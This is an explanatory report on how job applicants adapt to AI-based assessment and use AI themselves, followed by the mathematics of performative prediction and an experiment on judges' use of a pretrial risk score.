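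### Why a false belief still matters

Participants in the college study expected AI to emphasize analysis more than a human assessor would, rating its emphasis at 5.79 out of 7, compared with 4.19 for a human. But they knew nothing about the particular AI, and real tools may reward other things. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial tool that scores interview transcripts for communication and qualities such as dependability, composure and adaptability. It also scores programmers for problem-solving, but scores online content writers for relationship-building instead. A writer who plays down their people skills because they expect AI to reward analysis will probably get a lower score from this tool.

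Applicants may change their behavior because they suspect that AI is assessing them, even when it isn't. The hiring software company Equalture surveyed 1,421 people who had just completed its game-based assessment. The company's software doesn't use AI, according to an article from Rotterdam School of Management (2025). Yet the more respondents suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, the more they said they had adjusted their behavior, although the correlation was only 0.12.

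Two experiments with more than 2,300 people each come close to showing that the belief caused the adjustment, which a survey can't establish. In the first, some participants had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and they then ranked their attributes much as people assessed by a human did. In the second, some had to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, and they presented themselves as slightly more intuitive than people assessed by a human did. Everyone in these groups expected an algorithm to judge them, so the difference came from what they believed about it.

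What applicants have heard about an employer's software can change what the employer learns about them. Suppose two equally intuitive people apply for a job, and only one has watched a video claiming that AI prefers logical thinkers. That person may seem more analytical in the interview, whatever the software measures. In an article that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted as *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, Goergen and colleagues say that few companies seem to explain what their AI assesses, and that applicants exchange guesses on blogs and in videos.

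The researchers advise employers to be explicit about what the tool values. This would correct false beliefs, but it probably wouldn't stop people from adapting. Participants who thought about an algorithm's grasp of intuition presented themselves as even less analytical than people facing a human. Telling applicants that a human will make the final decision also helps only partly. In a further study, people who expected both an AI and a human still presented themselves as more analytical than people who expected only a human.

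### Working for an AI judge

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether an AI judge changes the work people do, not just how they describe themselves. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. About half knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions for interest, effort and accuracy, and the rest knew that a graduate student would. A caption in the top 30 percent for its picture earned a $1 bonus. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption.

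| | Workers judged by ChatGPT | Workers judged by a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Average time per caption, in seconds | 85 | 94 |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from graduate students, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Workers judged by an AI wrote more in less time and pasted in text about twice as often, which suggests they made more use of outside tools such as ChatGPT.

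Whether their work was worse depends on whether one adjusts for length. ChatGPT gave their captions lower grades, but the graduate students gave them slightly higher ones. The students also favored long captions, adding about one point for every extra 100 characters. At that rate, the 22 extra characters should have raised the grade by about 0.22 points, but it rose by only 0.10, so the captions were about 0.12 points worse than others of equal length. Almog and colleagues conclude that, adjusted for length, quality fell by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation, depending on the measure. An employer who doesn't care about length could reasonably reply that human readers preferred the captions written for ChatGPT.

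Pasting text from outside tools doesn't explain why the workers judged by ChatGPT wrote worse captions. The students gave pasted captions higher grades, so more pasting should have raised the average. ChatGPT also gave the workers it judged lower grades than those with a human judge, whether or not they pasted text. Pasting does seem to explain why the workers judged by ChatGPT were faster, since the difference in time disappears once pasting is taken into account. Almog and colleagues suggest that people may try harder for a human because a human's approval means more to them. When asked how happy a high grade made them, workers with a human judge gave a rating of 4.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.09 for those judged by ChatGPT.

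Writing a longer caption is gaming if the extra words are padding, but the students evidently found some value in the detail. Employers might also accept a small loss of quality, since grading all the captions by AI cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while the students cost $6,480.

### Dropping out of recorded interviews

People can also refuse to take part in an assessment. In 2024, Avery and colleagues advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to different next steps. Some only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested, and 94 had to schedule a live interview on Zoom. Most had to record answers to five questions on their own, with up to two minutes for each.

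| Next step | All applicants who completed it | Top tenth by résumé score | Top tenth by experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Live interview | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| Recorded interview | 40% | 44% | 36% |

The recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, or about 53 percent. The main deterrent was having to record an interview with nobody on the other end. About half of these applicants had learned that AI would score their answers, while the others expected a human to score the recording and dropped out almost as often. AI scoring lowered completion by 3 points, which is not statistically significant, and asking for video instead of audio lowered it by 6.

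The best-qualified applicants dropped out about as often as everyone else. The fall was 47 points among those with the best résumés and 53 among the most experienced, compared with 45 overall. Employers therefore cannot expect a recorded interview to put off only weak applicants. Women and men were equally likely to click the link, but women were 5.1 points less likely to complete the recorded interview.

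To find out why people dropped out, Avery and colleagues use a simple model in which someone completes an interview if

$$pV - C \ge U$$

where *p* is the chance of getting the job, *V* is what the job is worth to them, *C* is the cost of the interview and *U* is the value of their alternatives. They then asked 606 people with suitable skills to imagine an invitation to either a live or a recorded interview. Those invited to a recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35 percent of applicants, compared with 21 percent for a live one. Their answers implied that about 165 people would complete the recorded interview and 99 the live one.

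Suppose there is one job, worth $5,000 to an applicant, and everyone who completes the interview has an equal chance of getting it. If the interview is live and there are 99 rivals, that chance is worth $50. If it is recorded and there are 165, the chance is worth about $30. Someone who values the time and trouble at $40 will do only the live interview. Participants didn't expect the recorded interview to take more effort, but they rated it less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8 for the live one. Those who thought it unfair said they were less likely to complete it.

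Dropping out raises nobody's score, so it is neither gaming nor improvement. It changes whose scores the employer sees.

### What AI interviews add

Applicants seem less reluctant to talk with an AI that answers them. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with 70,000 applicants for real jobs, which were in customer service according to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. Either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each applicant, and human recruiters then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports that 18 percent more started work and 17 percent more were still there after 30 days. The people hired were no less productive.

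Jabarian and Henkel think this is because the AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more of the information recruiters need. Nearly four in five applicants who could choose their interviewer chose the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But glitches disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review their notes.

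*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) examines what recruiters gain from an AI interviewer made by micro1, where two of the four authors work. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technology jobs completed a conversation with the AI. Some recruiters saw its report, while others saw only résumés and a score based on them. Each recruiter made a shortlist, and a hiring manager who didn't know about the reports interviewed everyone on it. Of the people shortlisted with the report, 46 percent passed, compared with 29 percent of those shortlisted without it. With only 140 finalists, the true benefit could be from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment found a similar gain but, with 70 finalists, was too small to rule out no effect.

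The AI interview seems to help partly by catching exaggeration. In the second experiment, 21 percent of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill on their résumé but got the lowest possible rating for it. An independent software developer reviewed 60 of the interviews and agreed with 96 percent of the AI's judgments about whether people had shown a skill. AI assessment can therefore expose exaggeration while encouraging people to adapt in other ways.

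This interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and about 75 percent of the people invited never completed it. Their résumés were only slightly weaker than those of the people who did. Five months later, 16 percent of those who dropped out listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21 percent of those who completed the interview and failed it. Aka and colleagues take this as a sign that people who completed the interview were looking harder for work. If so, dropping out is better evidence of low interest in the job than of low ability.

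AI can also judge interviews that it doesn't conduct. Avery and colleagues had both human recruiters and the commercial tool score the recorded interviews, then checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles about a year later. The chance of having a new job or role was 7 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in the AI score, and 4 points higher for the same increase in the human score. The recruiters' scores for later answers closely followed their score for the first one, and varied with the time of day.

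The tool rated women higher than the recruiters did. Men made up 42 percent of the tool's top tenth and 63 percent of the recruiters' top group. The tool might therefore help an employer shortlist more women, even though the recorded format had put some of them off.

Even so, the AI scores explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job. Finding a job also doesn't show that someone does it well. And if other employers used the same tool, some applicants may have found work because it scored them highly again.

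### What applicants say about AI interviews

Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026), in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, analyzed 18,285 Reddit posts, comments and replies about recorded AI interviews and spoke to 17 applicants. About a quarter of the Reddit entries were about how to present oneself strategically, and another quarter were about feeling disrespected. Only 14 percent expressed positive acceptance. The proportions varied by forum. Self-presentation accounted for 38 percent of entries in a forum about interviews, and disrespect accounted for 44 percent in a forum for people critical of work. People who post about AI interviews aren't a representative sample of applicants, but other applicants can learn from their posts before an interview.

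Applicants often expected AI interviews to be like talking to a modern chatbot, partly because companies described them that way, but found them rigid and impersonal. Some used workarounds or deception, citing the unfairness of the process. Some neurodivergent applicants felt excluded and shared ways of coping.

Earlier research reviewed by Sakib and colleagues found that automated scoring of recorded interviews tends to reduce deception. This is compatible with the finding that people try to seem analytical to an AI, because they can do so by emphasizing certain true things about themselves, without lying.

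In a follow-up study with 180 people, Sakib and colleagues found that letting applicants edit their answers made them feel more in control and more competent. Editing also lets applicants polish what they say, so an employer who wants spontaneous answers might prefer not to allow it.

### Cover letters that anyone can write

Applicants also use AI. A cover letter written for a particular job used to be some evidence that the applicant had read the advertisement and made an effort. In April 2023, the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members a tool that writes such a letter with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined more than five million applications before and after the launch. They measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job post and whether the employer then contacted the freelancer.

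Freelancers with access to the tool wrote letters that matched the job posts more closely, especially if their earlier letters had been generic. But the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. Freelancers who still wrote every letter themselves therefore lost some of the benefit.

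Employers relied more on the platform's reputation score instead, and its correlation with replies rose by 22 percent. This shift favors established freelancers over newcomers. Generous customers can also inflate the reputation score, much as applicants can inflate the signal employers relied on before.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found a similar decline in the value of customized applications. They measured customization differently but used data from the same platform, so the two studies aren't fully independent. The release of GPT-4 a month before the tool's launch may also have contributed to the change. Despite the weaker signal, Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs filled or completed in the first few months.

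*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improves weaker applicants' letters the most but doesn't get applicants more interviews, because it mainly improves standard passages that matter less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more.

AI can make applicants' letters more or less informative. The economist Bo Cowgill, whose research is the subject of Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that the effect depends on who gains most from it. Suppose a strong applicant's letter would score 8 out of 10 without AI and a weak applicant's would score 4. If AI raises the scores to 9 and 8, employers can barely tell the two applicants apart. If it raises them to 10 and 5, because the strong applicant has more to tell it, the difference is clearer than before.

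Using AI to write a cover letter is gaming the assessment if the employer reads the letter as a test of effort or writing skill. But a good programmer who writes poor English may use AI to describe real experience more clearly, which makes the application more accurate. Cui and colleagues found that freelancers were more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing the AI's draft, so some of their own effort may still be visible in the letter.

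### Choosing among applicants who use AI

Qian and Yu ask how an employer should choose when some applicants are much better than others at polishing an application with AI. In their model, the employer can see an applicant's qualifications and work history but not a further quality, *x*, that matters for the job. The applicant submits a report of *x*, such as a letter or a take-home assignment, and can exaggerate it. Claiming *r* when the truth is lower costs

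$$c\left(\frac{r-x}{\theta}\right)$$

where θ is how good the applicant is at polishing and *c* is a function that rises ever more steeply. Getting the job is worth 1.

If *c* squares the number in brackets, nobody will exaggerate by more than θ, because *c* would then exceed the value of the job. If everyone had the same θ, the employer could allow for this by asking for a higher report, just as a lender can raise its cut-off when gaining points is equally hard for everyone. But suppose θ ranges from 1 to 9, and an employer who wants people with an *x* of at least 6 asks for a report of 8. Someone with an *x* of 0 and a θ of 8 can meet that requirement, but someone with an *x* of 6.5 and a θ of 1 will report 7.5 at most.

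Qian and Yu prove that as these differences grow, no hiring rule can gain much from the reports. The best rule gets closer to hiring on qualifications and work history alone, which they call strategic feature collapse. The freelance employers moved in this direction when they turned toward reputation scores. Qian and Yu assume that, among applicants with similar records, skill at polishing is unrelated to *x*. That may not hold if AI helps weaker applicants most.

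Reports can still be of some use. Qian and Yu propose a "dual-track" rule, under which the employer hires people with strong records without asking for a report. Some people whose records fall short can choose to meet a demanding report requirement instead. When applicants differ widely in their skill at polishing reports, only a few will be hired through this second track, but the rule captures nearly all the benefit that reports can still provide. It would also give a freelancer with no reviews a way to compete.

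The employer may have little reason to adopt such a rule, because the burden of producing the reports falls on applicants. Qian and Yu show that an employer who cares only about whom it hires may keep demanding reports that no longer affect its choice, and that applicants can lose almost as much in producing them as the jobs are worth. Even a useful requirement can take applicants a lot of time. In Aka and colleagues' second experiment, about 6,400 people completed the AI interview, spending more than 3,000 hours in total, for 35 places on a shortlist.

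## The mathematics of predictions that change what they predict

People can change the information that others judge them by, as job applicants do when they polish a cover letter with AI. A prediction can also change the outcome. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and that rate may cause the default. The bank will think its forecast was right, although the customer might have repaid a loan at a lower rate.

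### Whether a public forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in their survey *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that an authoritative forecast that reaches many people changes how they act, and so changes the economy. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because their forecasts don't change the weather.

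In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, argued that a public forecast can still come true if the forecaster allows for its effect. Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. When a forecast is published, the candidate loses half a point for each point the forecast is above 50, because some supporters feel safe staying at home. A forecast of 60 would be wrong, since the candidate would get 55, and a forecast of 55 would also be wrong, since the candidate would get 57.5. But a forecast of about 56.7 would come true, because the candidate would lose about 3.3 points.

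The general argument needs only a little calculus. Write *ŷ* for the forecast and *R(ŷ)* for the result that follows once the forecast is public, both as fractions between 0 and 1. A correct forecast satisfies

$$\hat{y} = R(\hat{y})$$

If the forecast is 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 1, the result can't be higher. So if the result changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal at some point from 0 to 1. This proves that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know *R* find that forecast. The proof also fails if a small change in the forecast can make the result jump.

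### A model and the data it produces

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended the problem to machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person. They write θ for the model's settings, such as the weights in a credit score, and *D*(θ) for the data that appear once an institution uses the model. Each record *z* contains facts about a person and that person's outcome. The data may change because people adapt strategically or because the institution treats them differently.

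A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the model is about one record. The performative risk is the expected loss on the data that the model's own use produces:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

The symbol θ appears twice on the right because the model both makes the predictions and affects the data. Ordinary machine learning leaves out the effect on the data.

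A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it produces any better:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

An institution that retrains a stable model on new data gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, so that each model competes on the data it would itself produce:

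$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

An institution can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on data the institution already has and seeing whether the model changes. To check whether the model is optimal, the institution would have to know what data every other model would have produced. This makes optimal models much harder to find and recognize, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field.

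### A bank that doubles its customers' risk

Imagine a bank whose customers all look the same on paper, so that its model is a single number θ, the predicted risk of default. The bank charges more when θ is higher, and the customers' true risk is

$$0.10 + 0.5\,\theta$$

If the bank predicted no risk and charged its lowest interest rate, 10 percent of customers would default. Its old records come from a time when it did this, so it first predicts 0.10. It then raises the rate, and 15 percent default. The bank retrains and predicts 0.15, which leads 17.5 percent to default. The next predictions are 0.175 and 0.1875, and they eventually settle at 0.20, where the prediction is accurate because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. The bank then has no reason to change its prediction, even though customers are twice as likely to default as they were at the lowest rate.

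Now measure the bank's mistakes by squared error. A customer who defaults adds (1 − θ)² and one who repays adds θ². Weighting each by how often it happens gives the performative risk:

$$(0.10+0.5\theta)(1-\theta)^2 + (0.90-0.5\theta)\,\theta^2 = 0.10 + 0.3\,\theta$$

The stable prediction of 0.20 therefore scores 0.16. The optimum, θ = 0, scores 0.10. It inaccurately predicts no defaults, but it leaves customers' risk of default at 10 percent.

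| Predicted risk | Customers who default once the bank uses it | Squared error on data from the 0.20 model | Squared error on the data it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 15% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 25% | 0.17 | 0.19 |

A bank that already predicts 0.20 can't find the best prediction by testing others on its current data. On those data, a prediction of 0 looks like the worst choice in the table, and it becomes the best only after the interest rate falls and fewer people default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between learning, which reduces error by fitting current conditions better, and steering, which reduces it by moving people toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

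Squared error doesn't measure profit, and a bank that charged nothing for a 10 percent risk might lose money. As a possible solution, Kehrenberg and colleagues mention predicting the risk of default separately for each interest rate. The bank could then say accurately that 10 percent would default at the lowest rate and 20 percent at the higher one, and use both figures to choose a rate. The problem in the example arises partly because the bank uses one number both as a forecast and as the basis for a price. Separate predictions wouldn't solve the problem if customers also changed their financial records in response to the model.

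### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is well behaved and

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The constant ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. When the model's settings change by some amount, the data change by at most ε times that amount. The "earth mover's distance" measures the change in the data as the least effort needed to turn the old data into the new, as if moving piles of soil. In the bank's case, raising the prediction by 0.10 makes 5 more customers in every 100 default, so ε is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5.

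The other two constants describe the loss. A higher γ means the loss curves more sharply around its lowest point, so the best model moves less when the data change. A higher β means a change in the data alters the slope of the loss more, so the best model moves further. For squared error both are 2, so γ/β is 1, and the bank's ε of 0.5 is below that.

The constants also determine how fast the predictions settle. If θ₀ is the first model and θₖ the model after *k* rounds of retraining, then

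$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|$$

For the bank, the number in brackets is 0.5, so each round halves the remaining distance to 0.20. Getting close to 0.20 takes only a few rounds, but those rounds may take years. A lender that retrained every two years would need three rounds, or six years, to get from 0.10 to 0.1875.

If people respond more strongly, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a threshold. A similar case would be a school that gives extra help to students whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least 50 percent. Suppose the students all look alike on paper, everyone who gets help graduates, and everyone else drops out. If the model predicts that all of them will drop out, they all get help and graduate. After retraining, the model predicts that nobody will drop out,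 so nobody gets help and they all drop out. The predictions alternate forever, and no single prediction is stable.

Many decisions use thresholds. Doctors may treat only patients whose predicted risk is high enough, and lenders set cut-off scores. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the assumption that people respond weakly and smoothly "patently false in practice".

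### How bad a stable model can be

When people respond only weakly to a model, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most

$$\frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

where *L*<sub>z</sub> is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. For the bank *L*<sub>z</sub> is 1, so the limit is 0.5, while the true distance is 0.20. A limit of 0.5 is not much of a guarantee when predictions can only run from 0 to 1.

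A stable model can even have the highest performative risk of any available model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with an example in which it happens whenever ε is greater than γ/(2β). Retraining still converges as long as ε is less than γ/β, so between these two values it converges to the worst model.

The bank's ε is half of γ/β. If its customers responded more strongly, with a true risk of 0.10 + 0.8θ, retraining would settle at a prediction of 0.50, and half the customers would default. The squared error would be 0.25, which is higher than for any other prediction and the same as the bank would get by predicting 50 percent without looking at any data.

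In this version, the bank could reduce its squared error to 0.10 by predicting 0 for everyone, in which case 10 percent would default, or by predicting 1 for everyone, in which case 90 percent would default. The two predictions are equally accurate, but the second is far worse for the customers. Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk therefore doesn't protect the people it scores.

Some predictions make what they predict less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of 84 works, uses the example of a hospital that gives follow-up care to patients who seem likely to return soon after discharge. Suppose the true risk of returning is 0.30 − 0.5θ, where θ is the predicted risk, because patients with a higher predicted risk get more care. The hospital predicts 0.30, and only 15 percent return. It retrains its model on that result, predicts 0.15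 and cuts back on care, so 22.5 percent return. With further retraining, the predictions alternate above and below 0.20 and gradually settle there.

The prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.275, which exaggerates the risk. It leads to enough extra care that only about 16 percent of patients return, compared with 20 percent under the accurate prediction. But exaggeration has drawbacks too. Fybish and Susnjak note that people may lose trust in forecasts that don't come true, even when the reason is that someone acted on them, as when a pandemic forecast leads to measures that limit the spread of the virus.

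Retraining can also hide how much a hospital's patients depend on follow-up care. If the care works, the new data make patients look healthier than they would be without it, and the retrained model will underestimate the risk for anyone who doesn't get it. When a prediction instead causes the outcome it predicts, the model looks more accurate than it should, which may encourage people to rely on it more.

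### Accurate predictions that are worth avoiding

The argument from the 1950s showed that a correct forecast exists if people respond smoothly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves the much stronger result that accurate predictions can always be found efficiently, however people respond, even if a small change in a prediction makes the outcome jump. The theorem covers predictions that affect outcomes but leave the recorded facts about people unchanged.

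By accurate, Perdomo means multicalibrated: predicted risks match default rates within smaller groups, such as young borrowers or people with short credit histories, as well as overall. In symbols,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[c(x,p)\,(y-p)\right]\right| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

where *x* stands for the facts about a person, *p* for the prediction and *y* for the outcome. Each function *c* in the collection *C* is a test that looks for errors among certain people or at certain levels of prediction, and τ is the error one is willing to tolerate.

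To find such predictions, an algorithm makes a prediction for one person, records the outcome, and sets the next prediction so that new errors offset old ones. This method works even when an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the prediction, so it works however real people respond. Once the algorithm has processed enough people, the final predictor uses a randomly chosen earlier version of it for each prediction. Collecting four times as many observations roughly halves the error, as it usually does when predictions don't affect outcomes.

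The school with the 50 percent threshold shows why the random choice matters. The school could give each student, at random, a predicted risk of either 49 or 50 percent. The half given 50 percent would get help and graduate, and the other half would drop out. The predictions would appear almost perfectly accurate in a test that grouped 49 and 50 percent together. But if the school had predicted 50 percent for everyone, all the students would have graduated.

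Perdomo's own example illustrates a similar point about error. In it, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. A predictor that randomly picks either 50 percent or a figure just above it passes every test that treats such close predictions alike. But its squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here, and it explains none of the variation in outcomes. Always predicting either 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01.

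Perdomo describes accurate predictions of this kind as often undesirable. The proof shows how bad they can be, but not how often real predictions are that bad. It does undermine the common defense that scores match what happens. The bank's prediction of 0.20 also matches what happens, and comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal that the bank had affected the result.

One alternative is to choose a loss function that rewards good outcomes. If the bank's loss were the number of defaults, its best prediction in the original example would again be 0. But the bank would then no longer be giving an honest forecast, and someone would have to decide which outcomes are good. Fybish and Susnjak report a similar objection from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who argues that letting values shape a model can damage its credibility. Khosrowi is also dissatisfied with the opposite policy of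 trying to cancel out a prediction's effects, since this may give up real benefits.

### Stability with fewer experiments

Farina and Perdomo use randomness to find stability in a wider range of cases, including those where people change their features as well as their outcomes. They consider a mixture of models, from which an institution draws one at random each time. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. A single stable model sometimes doesn't exist, and finding one can be so hard that no efficient method is known. But for convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, an institution can always get as close as it likes to a stable mixture.

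Earlier methods could require a great many trials, because the institution has to put each model into use to see how people respond. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. For a model with *d* adjustable settings and a tolerance of τ, their method needs roughly

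$$d\,\log(1/\tau)$$

deployments. Making the tolerance ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed number of deployments, whereas under earlier methods it multiplied them. When people respond weakly enough for εβ/γ to be 1 or less, the institution can average the models in the mixture that this method finds and use the result as a single stable model.

The method makes stability easier to reach but no more desirable. A lender that used a mixture would also have to explain why two identical applicants got different predictions. Researchers know much less about how to find optimal models. Farina and Perdomo write that every known method relies on significant simplifying assumptions about how people respond.

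### The power to steer people

A small bank's prediction may have little effect on a customer who can borrow elsewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a firm's ability to steer the people it makes predictions about its performative power, and define it as

$$P = \sup_{f \in F}\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}\left(z(u),\,z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

Here *U* is the group of people and *F* is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm. A person's data are *z*(*u*) now and would be *z*<sub>f</sub>(*u*) after the change *f*. The firm's power is the farthest that any one of these changes would move people's data, on average across the group.

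In the original bank example, a switch between defaulting and repaying counts as moving a customer's data by 1. If cutting the prediction from 0.20 to 0 would keep 10 of every 100 customers from defaulting and make no difference to the rest, the bank's performative power over default is at least 0.10. A firm with no performative power cannot change the people it predicts, so it can only learn about them.

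Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, in a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most of this power, and being able to tailor predictions to individuals increases it. In the model, alternatives outside the market reduce this power, and two firms offering perfectly interchangeable services have none. Competition may offer borrowers less protection than it does in this model. If every bank consults the same credit score, a customer with a low score will probably get similar offers everywhere.

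Measuring performative power usually takes an experiment, and one of the few worked examples comes from online search. Mendler-Dünner and other researchers used a browser extension to rearrange people's search results and found that consistently moving the top result down could divert as much as 66 percent of its traffic. Using assumptions about how many visitors reach a shopping comparison site through Google and how often the site ranks near the top, they estimated that Google could influence about 30 percent of the site's traffic.

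People can steer a firm too, if enough of them act together. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a strategy in which a group adds the same unusual signal to its data and pairs it with the outcome it wants the model to predict. The signal could be a hidden mark in a video, for example. If the group makes up a share α of the population and the signal otherwise appears in a share ξ of records, the chance that the model learns the link is at least

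$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

If 1 percent of people take part and their signal otherwise appears in one record in 10,000, the group's chance of success is about 99 percent. This result assumes that the firm fits its data perfectly. The basic version also requires the group to control the recorded outcome as well as the signal, which would be hard for borrowers because the lender records whether they repaid.

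### Why the response is hard to know

The bank example is easy to solve because it gives the formula for default, which a real bank doesn't know. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded how real data change across a range of models. Collecting such data would be expensive and sometimes unethical. Researchers typically start with invented data, or with real data plus an assumed response. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, tested retraining on real credit data but used a formula for how borrowers would change their features.

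Past data often can't show how much a prediction changed the outcome. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain that a model usually gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features. Suppose a lender assigns a high risk, and so a high interest rate, to everyone who has used more than 90 percent of their credit limit. If many of them default, the lender can't tell how much their existing debt contributed and how much the interest rate did, because nobody who had used that much of their limit got a lower rate.

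The three researchers identify conditions under which one can separate the two. The lender may have varied its predictions at random, so that similar borrowers got different ones. It may have sorted borrowers into a few risk bands. The jump in default at the edge of a band then reveals the effect of the prediction, provided that risk otherwise changes smoothly. Or its model may have turned borrowers' features into predictions in a much more complicated way than the features affect default. If defaults then follow the model's complicated pattern, the lender can attribute that part to the predictions. In each case the lender must have recorded its predictions along with borrowers' features and outcomes.

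The basic theory also assumes that the data have finished changing before the next model arrives, and that the same model always produces the same data. These assumptions seem doubtful in credit. Drivers respond to a navigation app within hours, but borrowers may take years to learn how a new scoring model treats them, and a lender may wait years to see who defaults. Someone who defaulted under one model also still has a damaged record under the next. Kehrenberg and colleagues review newer versions of the theory in which today's data also depend on yesterday's, so a model's effects can build up gradually.

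## Whether acting on a risk score brings about the predicted outcome

To learn whether a real prediction affects the outcome, researchers have to trace both whether someone treats a person differently because of the score and whether that treatment changes what happens to the person. If judges ignore a risk score, or if jail makes no difference to whether people commit crimes later, the score has no effect on later crime.

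A prediction is self-fulfilling if it causes the outcome it predicts, as the imaginary bank's does. It is self-defeating if it helps to prevent that outcome, as the hospital's does, and inert if it makes no difference. The same score can be any of these, depending on what people do with it. For example, a school that learns a student may drop out can find the student a tutor or give up on them.

### How judges use a pretrial score

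The Public Safety Assessment gives judges several risk scores, including one for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. People often miss court for more ordinary reasons than running away. APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025* describes a survey in two counties of people jailed for missing court. Among those who gave a single reason, 32 percent had not known about the hearing, 28 percent had no transport and 19 percent forgot. A court could respond to the same high score by reminding the defendant of the hearing, providing transport or jailing them.

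*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the risk score changes what judges do. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The printout showing the score also recommended whether to require cash bail. The preliminary results cover 1,891 people, whom the researchers followed for a year.

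| | Judge saw the score | Judge did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required no cash bail | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Defendant missed a court date | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| New criminal activity | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| New violent criminal activity | 6.3% | 5.2% |

On these figures, the score had almost no effect, although a trial of this size could miss an effect of three or four percentage points. The score probably added little because the judge already knew most of the information that went into it. Even when the judge could not see the score, people with higher scores got stricter decisions.

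The average may combine opposite effects for women and men. When the judge saw the score, the share who did not have to pay bail rose from 79 to 84 percent among women and fell from 74 to 72 percent among men. Imai and colleagues call the evidence for such a difference suggestive, and they found no substantial effect on racial gaps.

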